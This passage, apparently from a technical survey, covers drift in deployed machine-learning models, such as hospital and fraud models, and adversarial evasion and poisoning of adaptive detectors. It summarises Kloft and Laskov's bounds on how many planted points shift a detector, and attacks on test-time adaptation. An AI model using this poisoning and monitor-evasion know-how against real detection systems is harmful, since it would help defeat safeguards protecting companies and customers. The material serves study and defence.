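| Model from community hospitals used at academic hospitals | Yes |
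| Upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The laboratory results are the most surprising. The monitor found no shift after the upgrade for troponin, a marker of heart damage, although a careful designer would have listed that change in advance. It did find shifts when doctors changed how many tests they ordered for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. A change in doctors' habits therefore affected the model more visibly than a change in equipment. The troponin upgrade may hardly have mattered to this model, or it may have mattered only for groups too small to affect the overall distribution of predictions.

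The shifts in BNP and D-dimer testing reduced the model's performance mainly in certain patient groups. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. It fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. A hospital that tracked only overall performance could have missed much of this decline.

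Models transferred successfully from academic to community hospitals, but not from community to academic hospitals. In the latter case, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the model's alerts are correct, fell by 0.26. Subasri and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may arise because community hospitals admit more patients from nursing homes. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is well within the variation between runs. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

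Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from an interval of 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the model forget older patterns and overfit to recent ones. These settings were the best of many in one simulation, and the researchers caution that other hospitals would have to find their own.

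The paper's main reported result is that, during the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. This difference is hard to take at face value. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is at best slightly better than guessing. The paper does not give the two AUROCs. The result is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much it helped.

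### Two studies from the first wave of COVID-19

Two other studies measured the first wave's effect on models trained before it and found much smaller losses. They are now mainly of historical interest because their data end in the spring of 2020.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model to predict which patients at an emergency department in Southampton, England, would need admission. Its AUROC was 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the pandemic and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it. In the first weeks of the pandemic, in March 2020, far fewer people were walking in, and the remaining patients were older and more often needed admission, but the model's performance had not yet fallen significantly.

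Average precision, a common summary of how many predicted admissions are correct, even rose during the pandemic because a larger share of patients needed admission. But at a cutoff that caught three quarters of admissions, the model raised more false alarms among the patients who went home. Duckworth and colleagues proposed tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions, as an earlier warning. The contribution of breathing rate rose in March 2020, but it had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of flu, so the signal would not have identified the cause.

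*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) reports on 269 models trained on 102,666 operations at a German university hospital to predict deaths after surgery. Average AUROC fell from 0.92 in the first quarter of 2020 to 0.87 in April–May 2020, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate stayed at about 1 percent, so it cannot explain the fall. However, only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the later period died, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

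Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving recent data more weight, training only on the last six months before the pandemic, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these measures prevented the decline. Recent data do not help against a sudden event because they also predate it.

### Mapping the system around the model

Most context changes are harder to notice than a pandemic, and a drift alarm alone does not show which change has occurred. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of an online shop where visits from younger users suddenly drop. Three different causes could produce the same statistics, but each calls for a different response. If a marketing campaign aimed at older customers has temporarily changed the mix, the shop should wait. If a competitor has attracted the younger users,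 the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, engineers have to repair the software.

After reviewing 94 studies, Leest and colleagues propose replacing isolated statistics with a map of the whole system. One part covers the outside world: customer groups, the causes of their behavior, external events, and the values that valid data can take. The other covers the technology: where each input comes from, which programs transform it, how old the model is, and what limits apply to the final decisions. In many organizations this knowledge exists only in chat messages and personal notes.

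A follow-up by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, turns the map into a search procedure. Engineers first find the part of the system where the shift began, such as the data pipeline, the model or the rules that act on its scores. They then look for a faulty component inside that part. If they find none, they check whether a known outside event explains the shift. At each step they compare a quantity with its direct causes. For payment amounts in the fraud example,

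P(amount) = Σ P(merchant type) · P(amount | merchant type), summed over merchant types.

If amounts rise because the company has signed up more airlines, only P(merchant type) has changed. If amounts rise at every type of merchant while the mix stays the same, the cause may be a recording error or another influence missing from the map. The procedure can also fail to identify a cause, when neither a fault nor a known outside event explains the shift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes the main benefit of this approach as faster debugging and fewer unnecessary responses such as retraining.

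For the fraud screen, a simple version of the map could take the form of a register that pairs each assumption with a check.

| Condition | Written assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only the payment-approval program receives the score | Weekly list of programs that request scores |
| Decision | A high score declines one payment and does not affect the account | Approval for every new use |
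| Cost of error | A missed fraud costs €100, a declined genuine payment €5 | Quarterly recalculation |
| Recording | Amounts are in euros | Daily median amount for each merchant |
| After a decline | The cardholder receives a message and can confirm the payment | Share of messages delivered and answered |
| Outcomes | Nearly all disputes arrive within 30 days | Monthly count of later disputes |
| Outside events | The company knows about holidays and new merchants in advance | Shared calendar |
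| Model | The current model is at most a week old | Training date |
| Limits | The system declines 300 to 600 payments a day | Daily count |

The limits in the last row allow for some variation around the 450 payments that the screen normally declines each day. A change in the users, the decision or the cost of an error might not show up in the payment data, so a drift monitor could not replace those checks.

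### Can anyone list the unexpected?

Nobody can list unanticipated changes in advance, and a longer list of possible events may still omit the next one. Kagerbauer and colleagues write that it is also impossible to predict how sudden changes in patients or operations will affect a model.

But a register can list the conditions that must hold without listing everything that could break them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, similarly describes monitoring as starting with the system's expected behavior and acceptable operating ranges. Suppose a merchant with 2,000 payments a day installs new software that sends amounts in cents, so that a €40 purchase arrives as 4,000. If the model declines all of these payments, the daily total of declined payments rises from 450 to about 2,440 and exceeds the limit on the first day, without anyone having to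 foresee the software update. Engineers can then use the merchant's median amount to find the cause, and convert the amounts instead of retraining the model. Fraud labels would not have revealed the problem, because cardholders do not dispute payments that never went through.

Leest and Raibulet's review contains a similar invented case. A company sends discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, and its limit on discounts triggers an alarm when it sends 22 percent more than the week before. The team rules out holidays, a change in customers' ages and a competitor's campaign. It then finds that an update has moved the length of each visit to a new field and left the old one empty in about 35 percent of records. The limit triggered the alarm even though the update was not on the team's list of possible causes.

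This reply has limits. A merchant with only 100 payments a day would have raised the number of declines to about 550, which is within the permitted range, so only the check on amounts would have caught the error. Some assumptions also seem too obvious to write down until they fail, so a register cannot cover them. A company can add an assumption after it causes an incident, but that is too late to prevent that incident.

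A register also needs people who keep it up to date. Poddar and colleagues divide this work by the kind of change. Data scientists investigate changes in the patient population, engineers watch for broken or restructured data sources, and the clinician who leads the project watches for new treatments that alter the decision. At a payment company, whoever approves new uses of the score would take the clinician's role, because engineers may never hear of those uses.

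There is no direct evidence yet that maps or registers reduce failures. The review by Leest and colleagues describes proposed methods but does not compare their results, and the follow-up calls for controlled experiments and case studies. The full tracing procedure also requires a company to follow individual records through every program, which is expensive. A fraud team could start with the short register, since most of its checks use information the company already has.

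## Adversarial influence

Adversarial influence is a deliberate attempt to mislead the system, whereas drift and context change can happen without one. It takes two main forms. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the current model misjudges it, for example by making a payment with a stolen card look like an ordinary purchase. In poisoning, the attacker supplies data that the system learns from, so that its later model is wrong. Evasion also works against a fixed model, whereas poisoning requires one that has yet to be trained, such as the new model the payment company trains every week.

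### Kinds of attack

Security researchers have long classified attacks by whether they affect training or prediction, and by whether they aim to cause missed detections or false alarms.

| | Aim: missed fraud | Aim: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on prediction (evasion) | A ring disguises its payments as ordinary purchases | Someone makes a competitor's customers look suspicious, so that the screen declines them |
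| Attack on training (poisoning) | Planted examples teach the model that a fraud method is harmless | False disputes teach the model that a shop's genuine customers are fraudsters |

Attacks that cause false alarms can also be expensive. In the example, 20 wrongly declined payments cost the company as much as one missed fraud.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, keeps the distinction between training and deployment but lists three attacker goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown stops other people from relying on the system. A privacy compromise reveals the training data or the model itself, which often helps the attacker prepare an evasion attack.

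The taxonomy also divides poisoning into several types. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions for a few chosen ones. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give wrong predictions for any input that contains a particular pattern, so the attacker has to control some training data and some later inputs. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly. An attack is "clean-label" if the attacker can choose training examples but not their labels.

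The older grid and the NIST terms don't match exactly. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with drift, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors while those readings are collected can make a later attack look normal. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability poisoning, although its effect is a missed detection. For a fraud screen, the older grid is better for estimating damage because missed fraud and false alarms have different costs. The NIST terms are better for describing what an attacker has to control.

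### Points of entry

An outsider can influence the fraud screen in five places without breaking into the company's computers.

The most obvious way to influence a system is through its input, since whoever makes a payment chooses the amount, the merchant and the time. Attackers can evade detection this way without advanced mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues also report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks.

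The same people can influence the training data, because payments that the screen scores today become training examples later. Vassilev and colleagues list real cases of poisoning, all in systems that kept learning after release, although they consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which caused that family to be misclassified.

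Attackers can also influence a system through its outcome labels. A false dispute causes a genuine payment to be labelled as fraud, while unnoticed fraud is labelled as genuine. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested the effect of fraud in data that a detector treats as legitimate. On one dataset, 5 percent contamination reduced the detection of one type of camouflaged attack from 80.5 to 68.2 percent, but on another dataset, detection rose from 65.5 to 70 percent. The contamination consisted of ordinary fraud that had not been selected to do damage. Its 5 percent share is also far higher than unnoticed fraud could reach in a system where only 0.2 percent of payments are fraudulent.

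Some systems receive user feedback sooner than they receive disputes. If merchants can mark payments as genuine or fraudulent, a dishonest merchant can vouch for an accomplice's payments. An analyst's verdict is harder to falsify, but a fraudulent payment that looks genuine can still deceive the analyst.

An attacker can exploit the drift detector by hiding a change from it or by setting off false alarms. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that many common detectors, which compare data from two time windows, cannot detect certain changes even with unlimited data. Combining detectors can reduce this weakness.

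A drift detector can make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both the detector and the classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated a company whose analysts inspect the files that its detector ranks as most unusual, usually the top 500. Larger alterations generally fooled the malware classifier more often. But with one of the two detectors tested, very large alterations made the overall attack less successful, because the altered files looked unfamiliar. Planting more poisoned files sometimes also made the attack less successful.

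The same arrangement also lets an attacker influence the training data. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a company added the files its detector rated most unusual to its training data, so the detector's output partly determined which poisoned files were included. Many attacks succeeded even though the simulation assumed that analysts labelled every added file correctly. It also assumed that every added file came from the attacker, which makes this a worst case.

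### Three marks of adversarial drift

An evasion campaign changes the data, so it can look like ordinary drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three features that distinguish adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed model, and the change is meant to defeat that model.

If only the malicious class changes, P(x|1), the distribution of fraudulent payments, shifts while P(x|0), the distribution of genuine payments, stays the same. This fits evasion well, since a fraud ring changes its own payments while other customers shop as before. It fits poisoning less well, because false disputes move genuine payments into the recorded fraud class, and planted purchases that are genuine change the genuine class. The fraud class can also change alone without any fraudster adapting. For example, if the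 police arrest a ring that specialized in electronics, the remaining frauds will look different.

Adversarial change depends on the deployed model when the attacker has probed it and learned what it accepts. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that designers can partly control where attacks will appear, and propose keeping a second model hidden and watching for growing disagreement between the two. But attackers do not always need access to the model they want to fool. According to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often test early versions on public detection tools and revise them until no tool detects them. A fraud method developed against one bank may likewise work against another. Honest behavior can also depend on the model. Customers whose payments are often declined by a bank's fraud model may start using another card, which changes the data without any attack.

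Intent to defeat the model is the hardest feature of adversarial influence to check, because the data do not record anyone's intentions. A fraud ring may switch to gift cards because they are easy to resell, without knowing that the screen is weak at catching gift card fraud. Sethi and Kantardzic add that adversarial drift matters only if the model's performance drops, but poisoning can leave performance unchanged until the attacker exploits it. Suppose someone plants 500 harmless payments a day and the screen correctly approves them all. Daily errors stay at 350 while payments rise from 100,000 to 100,500, so the error rate falls from 0.350 to 0.348 percent.

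The three marks therefore describe well an attacker who probes a model and then evades it, but they are a poor test for adversarial influence in general. They are more useful as questions for an investigation. Once the labels arrive, a company can check whether only fraud has changed. It can also check whether someone made a series of small test payments beforehand.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, suggest another way to tell real drift from attacks. They expect real drift to become more prominent over time, and attacks to be intermittent and make up a small share of the data. This also has exceptions, since Christmas shopping is a real change that comes and goes, and a successful fraud method can last for months.

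### Corrupted examples and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways of poisoning a system that learns from a data stream. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples by changing their labels or features. In a concept-based attack, the planted examples form a coherent pattern, such as an invented wave of fraud at one supermarket chain. An outlier filter may catch scattered errors, but it will probably miss a group of mutually consistent examples. The attacker needs to know more about the real data to construct such a group.

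Corrupted examples can hinder adaptation. Suppose fraudsters move to small gift-card purchases, and 100 of the 1,000 such purchases each day are now fraudulent. A correctly updated model would estimate a 10 percent chance of fraud, which is above the 4.8 percent cutoff, and decline these purchases. If 60 of the frauds are labeled genuine, the recorded fraud rate is 4 percent, and the model keeps approving all 1,000 purchases. Approving the 100 frauds costs the company €10,000 a day, while declining the 900 genuine purchases would cost €4,500.

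Adversaries can also make a model adapt too much. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily voucher purchases are fraudulent, few enough that the screen should approve them all. Thirty false disputes raise the recorded fraud rate from 2 to 5 percent, and the model starts to decline voucher purchases. The daily cost rises from €2,000 to €4,900.

A false concept can misdirect adaptation. The invented supermarket fraud may trigger a drift alarm when nothing has changed, and the system then replaces a good model with one trained on the false pattern. If the false concept arrives during a real change and contradicts it, the two can cancel each other out, and the model learns neither the old pattern nor the new one properly.

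Korycki and Krawczyk tested both kinds of attack on 12 data streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial, and six came from real sources such as network intrusions, sensors and particle physics. For the instance-based attack, they changed the labels of 5 to 25 percent of examples at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They compared five existing drift detectors with their own, a neural network that learns what the stream normally looks like and limits the influence of suspicious examples. All six detectors used the same type of classifier.

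The table gives the average robustness scores across the 12 streams for the new detector and for WSTD, the highest-ranked existing detector.

| Attack | Share of examples with labels | WSTD | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Corrupted examples | 5–30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The new detector scored highest on every stream, but the size of its advantage is unclear. The paper defines the score as the proportion of performance lost, which would make lower scores better, yet it ranks higher scores as better. The accuracy curves and the discussion support the ranking, so the order of the detectors is more reliable than the scores.

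The false concepts had a surprisingly large effect. A hundred of them total 25,000 examples, which is 2.5 percent of the shortest streams and about 0.3 percent of the longest, yet Korycki and Krawczyk report that the existing detectors eventually did worse than random guessing. On the longest stream, a classifier would have about 96,000 real examples between one false concept and the next to help it recover, so this result needs independent confirmation. The attacks were also artificial, and none of the streams contained card payments. The study is best read as an early demonstration that coherent poisoned examples can do more harm than a larger number of random errors.

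More recent work shows that drift alarms are a poor way to recognize poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, corrupted the training labels of five online learners on a dataset of network traffic and counted the alarms from a common drift detector. With a simple decision tree, the detector raised 13 alarms both on clean data and when 40 percent of the labels were false. With a learner that combines several trees, the count rose from 0 to 15. Korycki and Krawczyk had expected scattered corruption not to cause false drift alarms, but at this high rate it apparently can.

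The simple tree's accuracy stayed at 94.2 percent under the attack, but its other scores are exactly what a model would get by always predicting the more common class. Such a model is useless for telling the classes apart, so the stable accuracy alone is not evidence of robustness. The accuracy did not fall because the same class remained the more common one in the training data, even with 40 percent of the labels false.

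Nwokoye and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a defense that adds deliberately corrupted examples during training. With one learner, it raised accuracy from 5.5 to 90.6 percent when every label was false. But it reduced accuracy from 93.6 to 11.2 percent on clean data, and from 28.6 to 15.3 percent when 40 percent of labels were false. This is probably because the defense flips labels in the same way as the attack, which, with only two classes, corrects false labels but corrupts true ones. A company that doesn't know whether an attack is under way could not safely use this defense.

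### Gaming and real improvement

Ordinary people, as well as criminals, change their behavior to get a better score. Suppose a lender predicts an applicant's risk of default from their income and the largest balance owed on any one account, and lends if the predicted risk is below 10 percent. An applicant who owes €12,000 on one account has a predicted risk of 12 percent, which is accurate. The applicant learns the rule and considers three ways to get the loan.

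| Action | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Are the inputs true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the debt down to €6,000 | 8% | 8% | Yes |
| Split the debt between two accounts of €6,000 | 8% | 12% | Yes |
| Report twice the real income | 8% | 12% | No |

All three actions are deliberate attempts to change the decision, so motive does not distinguish manipulation from improvement. A better test is whether the actual risk falls along with the predicted risk. Paying down the debt is a real improvement, even if the applicant does it only for the score, because the model's prediction remains accurate. Misreporting income is evasion and also dishonest. Splitting the debt is evasion too, because it makes the prediction inaccurate, but every input is true and the applicant may have broken no rule.

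A monitor has to treat splitting the debt as evasion, just as it would treat a lie, because both raise the lender's expected loss in the same way. Splitting is arguably not manipulation, since the applicant only followed a bad rule that the lender chose. For that reason the lender should not accuse the applicant of fraud, and should fix the rule by counting total debt.

The same action can be partly gaming and partly improvement. Splitting the debt might lower the interest and reduce the actual risk to 11 percent, which would make it partly an improvement. Paying down debt can be partly gaming if the applicant borrows the money from a relative or runs the debt up again after getting the loan. In past data, people with low debt may also have defaulted less often partly because they were careful with money. If so, a careless applicant who pays down debt once would become safer, but less so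 than the model predicts. The lender can find out how much safer only by comparing predictions with later repayments, which takes longer than waiting for card disputes.

The lender's approval cutoff affects what the model learns. If applicants pay down their debts, this causes only covariate shift, and the model stays accurate. Splitting debts causes concept drift, because the same record now includes riskier people. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants with a predicted risk of 8 percent have split their debts and have an actual risk of 12 percent. The group's average risk is then 9 percent, and a retrained model will assign that figure to everyone in it. If half the group has split their debts, the average reaches 10 percent, and the lender will refuse all of them, including those who paid down their debts.

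A lender that regards every attempt to raise a credit score as an attack has a reason to keep its scoring rule secret, and applicants then cannot find out how to become better credit risks. Publishing the rule does less harm if it relies on factors that affect the risk of default and that the lender can verify, such as total debt and documented income.

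## Why faster adaptation can make manipulation cheaper

To follow drift, a model must give recent data more weight than old data. Attackers can supply some of that recent data, and the more each new example counts, the fewer they need to change the model's behavior. A system that adapts faster should therefore be easier to manipulate.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes this argument for a simple detector of unusual network traffic. It derives how many poisoned examples an attacker must plant to shift the detector by a given amount. The argument holds for this detector if the attacker supplies all the new data, but not if the attacker controls only a limited share.

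### A detector built around an average

The detector describes each item, such as a web request, by a list of numbers, so that every item is a point in space. It calculates the mean c of its n training points and flags any new point x that lies farther than a fixed radius r from that mean:

flag x if ‖x − c‖ > r.

The detector classifies every point inside this sphere as normal. When a new point falls inside, the detector adds it to the training data and recalculates the mean. It does not learn from points it flags, and the radius stays the same.

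Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request A, which lies outside the sphere. The attacker cannot alter the existing training data but can send new requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that the original data were clean and that the attacker always knows the mean. The second assumption is cautious but plausible, because anyone who can observe the same traffic can estimate the mean.

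The attacker's best point to send is on the line from the mean to A, at the edge of the sphere. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer in would move the mean less. Once the detector accepts the point, the mean moves slightly towards A and the sphere moves with it. The attacker then sends another point at the new edge and repeats this until the sphere contains A.

Let D be the distance the mean has moved towards A, measured in radii. If A starts six radii from the mean, D has to reach 5, since the sphere covers the last radius.

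### Keeping all data or forgetting some

If the detector keeps all its data, the first planted point becomes one of n + 1. It lies one radius from the mean, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + 1) radii. The next point moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i planted points,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The logarithm is an upper limit because each term 1/k is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between k − 1 and k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

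i ≥ n · (e^D − 1).

The effort grows exponentially with D because every planted point stays in the data and reduces the effect of the next one. Nelson and Joseph had already reported this exponential growth in 2006.

Now suppose the detector has a fixed window of n points, so that one point has to leave whenever another enters. In the version that is easiest to analyze, the detector removes an imaginary point located exactly at the current mean. The new point then always has a weight of 1/n, however many came before it. Each planted point moves the mean by 1/n radii, so

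D = i/n, or i = n · D.

The effort now grows only in proportion to D. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two formulas give the following numbers.

| Required shift D | Planted points if the detector keeps all data | Planted points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 105 | 100 |
| 1 | at least 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | at least 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | at least 147,400 | 5,000 |

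Forgetting cuts the number of planted points needed for a shift of five radii by a factor of about 29. For a shift of 0.1 radii, it makes almost no difference unless the detector that keeps everything has already built up a long history. If that detector holds a million honest points, shifting it by 0.1 radii would take about 105,000 planted points.

Real sliding windows usually drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this case as similar, and the number of planted points needed does still grow in proportion to D, but it can be smaller than the formula suggests. The legitimate points that drop out lie behind the moving mean, so removing them pushes it further forward. If those points average to the original mean, repeating the calculation step by step for D = 5 gives about 2,700 planted points instead of 5,000.

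Another option is to remove the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve more of the variety in the data. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 training points and up to 500 planted ones. The mean again moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster than i/n when each point consisted of many numbers.

The weight of each new point also determines how quickly the detector adapts to legitimate change. Suppose customers' habits shift by half a radius and the detector still accepts all their data. With a fixed window of 1,000 points, the mean covers half the distance after about 700 new points and 90 percent after about 2,300. A detector that keeps every point and starts with 1,000 needs 1,000 new points to cover half the distance and 9,000 to cover 90 percent. If it starts with a million, it needs one million and nine million, and customers may have changed their habits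 again by then.

Doubling a fixed window doubles the attacker's effort, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to real drift. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. They reject keeping all the data because the detector could then hardly adapt.

### When the attacker controls only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point, but in most systems honest users supply the majority. Let v be the attacker's share of the incoming data. Each planted point moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. Each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, because honest points still center on the original mean. The expected movement per new point is therefore

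[v − (1 − v) · D] / n.

This is positive at the start, when D is zero, and shrinks as the mean moves away from the honest data. The two forces balance when

D = v/(1 − v).

An attacker who supplies 10 percent of the data can expect to move the mean by only about 0.11 radii (0.1/0.9), no matter how long the attack continues. To hold the mean five radii away, the attacker would have to supply about 83 percent of the data.

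This limit does not depend on the window length n, so a shorter window lets the mean approach the limit sooner but does not raise it. The argument that faster adaptation makes a system easier to mislead depends on attackers being able to supply as much of the recent data as they need, which a cap on their share prevents. The rest of the argument still holds, since the model must still discard old data and each new point still counts for more when it does.

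A short window carries some extra risk even with a cap. The limit applies to the average outcome, and the mean of a small window fluctuates more, so an attack that should fail on average may succeed by chance.

The calculation also assumes that honest behavior does not drift, which is questionable for a system designed to follow drift. If honest users move towards A, their movement adds to the attacker's.

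A further assumption is that the detector accepts every honest point, even those outside the shifted sphere. In practice it would reject some, mainly those on the side away from A, which would have pulled the mean back most strongly. These rejections raise the attacker's share of the accepted data. If the attacker sends 10 percent of the points and the detector rejects half of the honest ones, the attacker's share becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18 percent. The sphere then moves farther, so the detector rejects more honest points and the attack speeds up.

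Kloft and Laskov prevent this with a limit α on the share of honest points that the detector flags by mistake. If false positives exceed the limit, the system stops the attack by restoring a safe earlier state. With this rule, and if the honest data are symmetric along the direction of the attack,

expected D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

For v = 10 percent and α = 0.5 percent, the bound is 0.117, barely above the earlier 0.111. With a lax limit of α = 10 percent, the bound doubles to 0.235.

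Natural drift also raises false positives, so a system that halts learning when they rise may stop adapting just when it most needs to. Someone who only wants the model to become outdated could also trigger the halt on purpose.

### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests and added 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code). The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

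In the 2010 version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov first let the attacker supply all the new data to a detector with 250 training points. The attacker had to overwrite at most 35 percent of those points before the detector accepted the exploit. The mean moved about half as fast as i/n, probably because the attacker had to build valid web requests and could only approximate the ideal points.

Against a detector with 1,000 training points, each exploit had to move the mean by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii. By calculation, this would require the attacker to supply 5.5 to 15.2 percent of the traffic. By these figures, a 5 percent cap on the attacker's share would have stopped all 20 exploits, and a 10 percent cap would have stopped 15.

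In a simulation of the exploit with the highest requirement, 15.2 percent, the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14 percent of the data and succeeded at 16 percent. This closely matches the requirement, but only this exploit was simulated.

The exponential result also matters less at such short distances. Against a detector starting with 1,000 points, the most distant exploit would have required at least 196 planted points if the detector kept all its data and 179 if it used a fixed window. Keeping all the data would have given little protection against these attacks, whereas a cap on the attacker's share would have given a lot.

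### How far the result carries to other models

This detector has a single mean, so every honest point helps counteract any attack. A fraud model, however, can learn a different rule for each kind of payment, in which case honest supermarket purchases do little to correct a false pattern in voucher purchases. In the earlier voucher example, 30 false disputes a day, equal to 3 percent of voucher purchases but only 0.03 percent of all payments, were enough to make the screen decline genuine customers.

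A cap on anyone's share of total payments would not have prevented that attack. The company would need separate caps for smaller groups, such as each merchant or type of purchase. Even 3 percent may be too much where the model's decision is close to the cutoff. Damage may also track effort less regularly in other models, as it did in Yang and colleagues' malware simulation.

Kloft and Laskov's formulas do not cover neural networks, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. The most relevant ones concern test-time adaptation, which uses unlabelled inputs, so the attacker does not have to falsify labels.

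### Poisoning during test-time adaptation

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four test-time adaptation methods on image recognition. Without access to the target model's parameters or outputs, the attacker trained a substitute model on different images, altered pictures until they misled the substitute, and then sent those pictures to the target.

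One of the four methods, TENT, adjusts a small part of a neural network to make its predictions more confident. Cong and colleagues sent it 40 batches of 200 images, each batch with a 20 percent chance of being poisoned. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points on ordinary images, 4.9 on images with artificial fog, 6.6 on blurred images and 11.6 on images with altered contrast. Because the same poisoning rate did four times as much damage on one test set as on another, it is hard to set a single tolerable rate.

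A comparison with a related method, RPL, fits the idea that more adaptable methods are also more vulnerable. RPL's loss function reacts less strongly to uncertain predictions.

| | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fog after 40 honest batches | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy on altered contrast after 40 honest batches | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Points lost on fog after 40 poisoned batches | 12.5 | 7.7 |
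| Points lost on altered contrast after 40 poisoned batches | 15.2 | 10.1 |

Poisoned data harmed TENT considerably more, although TENT also learned slightly more from honest data. Cong and colleagues also found TTT easier to attack than the other three methods, which they attribute to TTT updating far more of the network. However, these comparisons are between whole methods, which differ in more than how fast or how much they adapt.

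Fast adaptation can also help a model recover from poisoning. Cong and colleagues tested a method that updates after every image, using 500 poisoned and 500 honest images. Accuracy on blurred images was 44.4 percent when the poisoned images came last and 66.2 percent, about the normal level for the adapted model, when the honest ones came last. Later honest data can therefore undo the poisoning, but by then the model may already have made many wrong decisions, and an attacker can time the poison to arrive just before the inputs that matter.

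Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by giving attackers too much power. Some attackers could see the model's current parameters or other users' images, and others sent all their poisoned data before normal use began. Cong and colleagues tested that last arrangement, but they also tested a mix of poisoned and honest data. In the new study, the attacker knows only the model's original parameters and has to send poisoned images while other people are using the system.

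Under these conditions, earlier attacks did little harm to the more advanced methods. An adapted version of Cong and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error rate from 19.7 to 33.8 percent, but raised CoTTA's only from 16.5 to 16.6 percent. CoTTA updates through a slowly changing average of past versions of the model.

Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks that obeyed the same restrictions. The table gives the error rates under the more damaging one for TENT and for SAR, a method that adds safeguards against unreliable inputs. The images came from CIFAR10-C, a set of small pictures with artificial distortions.

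| Share of poisoned data | Error rate of TENT | Error rate of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 20% | about 19% |
| 10% | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 26.8% |

A fixed model, which did not adapt, got 43.8 percent of these images wrong. With 10 percent poisoned data, TENT therefore lost about four fifths of what it had gained by adapting, and with 20 percent it did much worse than the fixed model. The claim that earlier work overstated the threat is right for methods with good safeguards, but not for simple ones.

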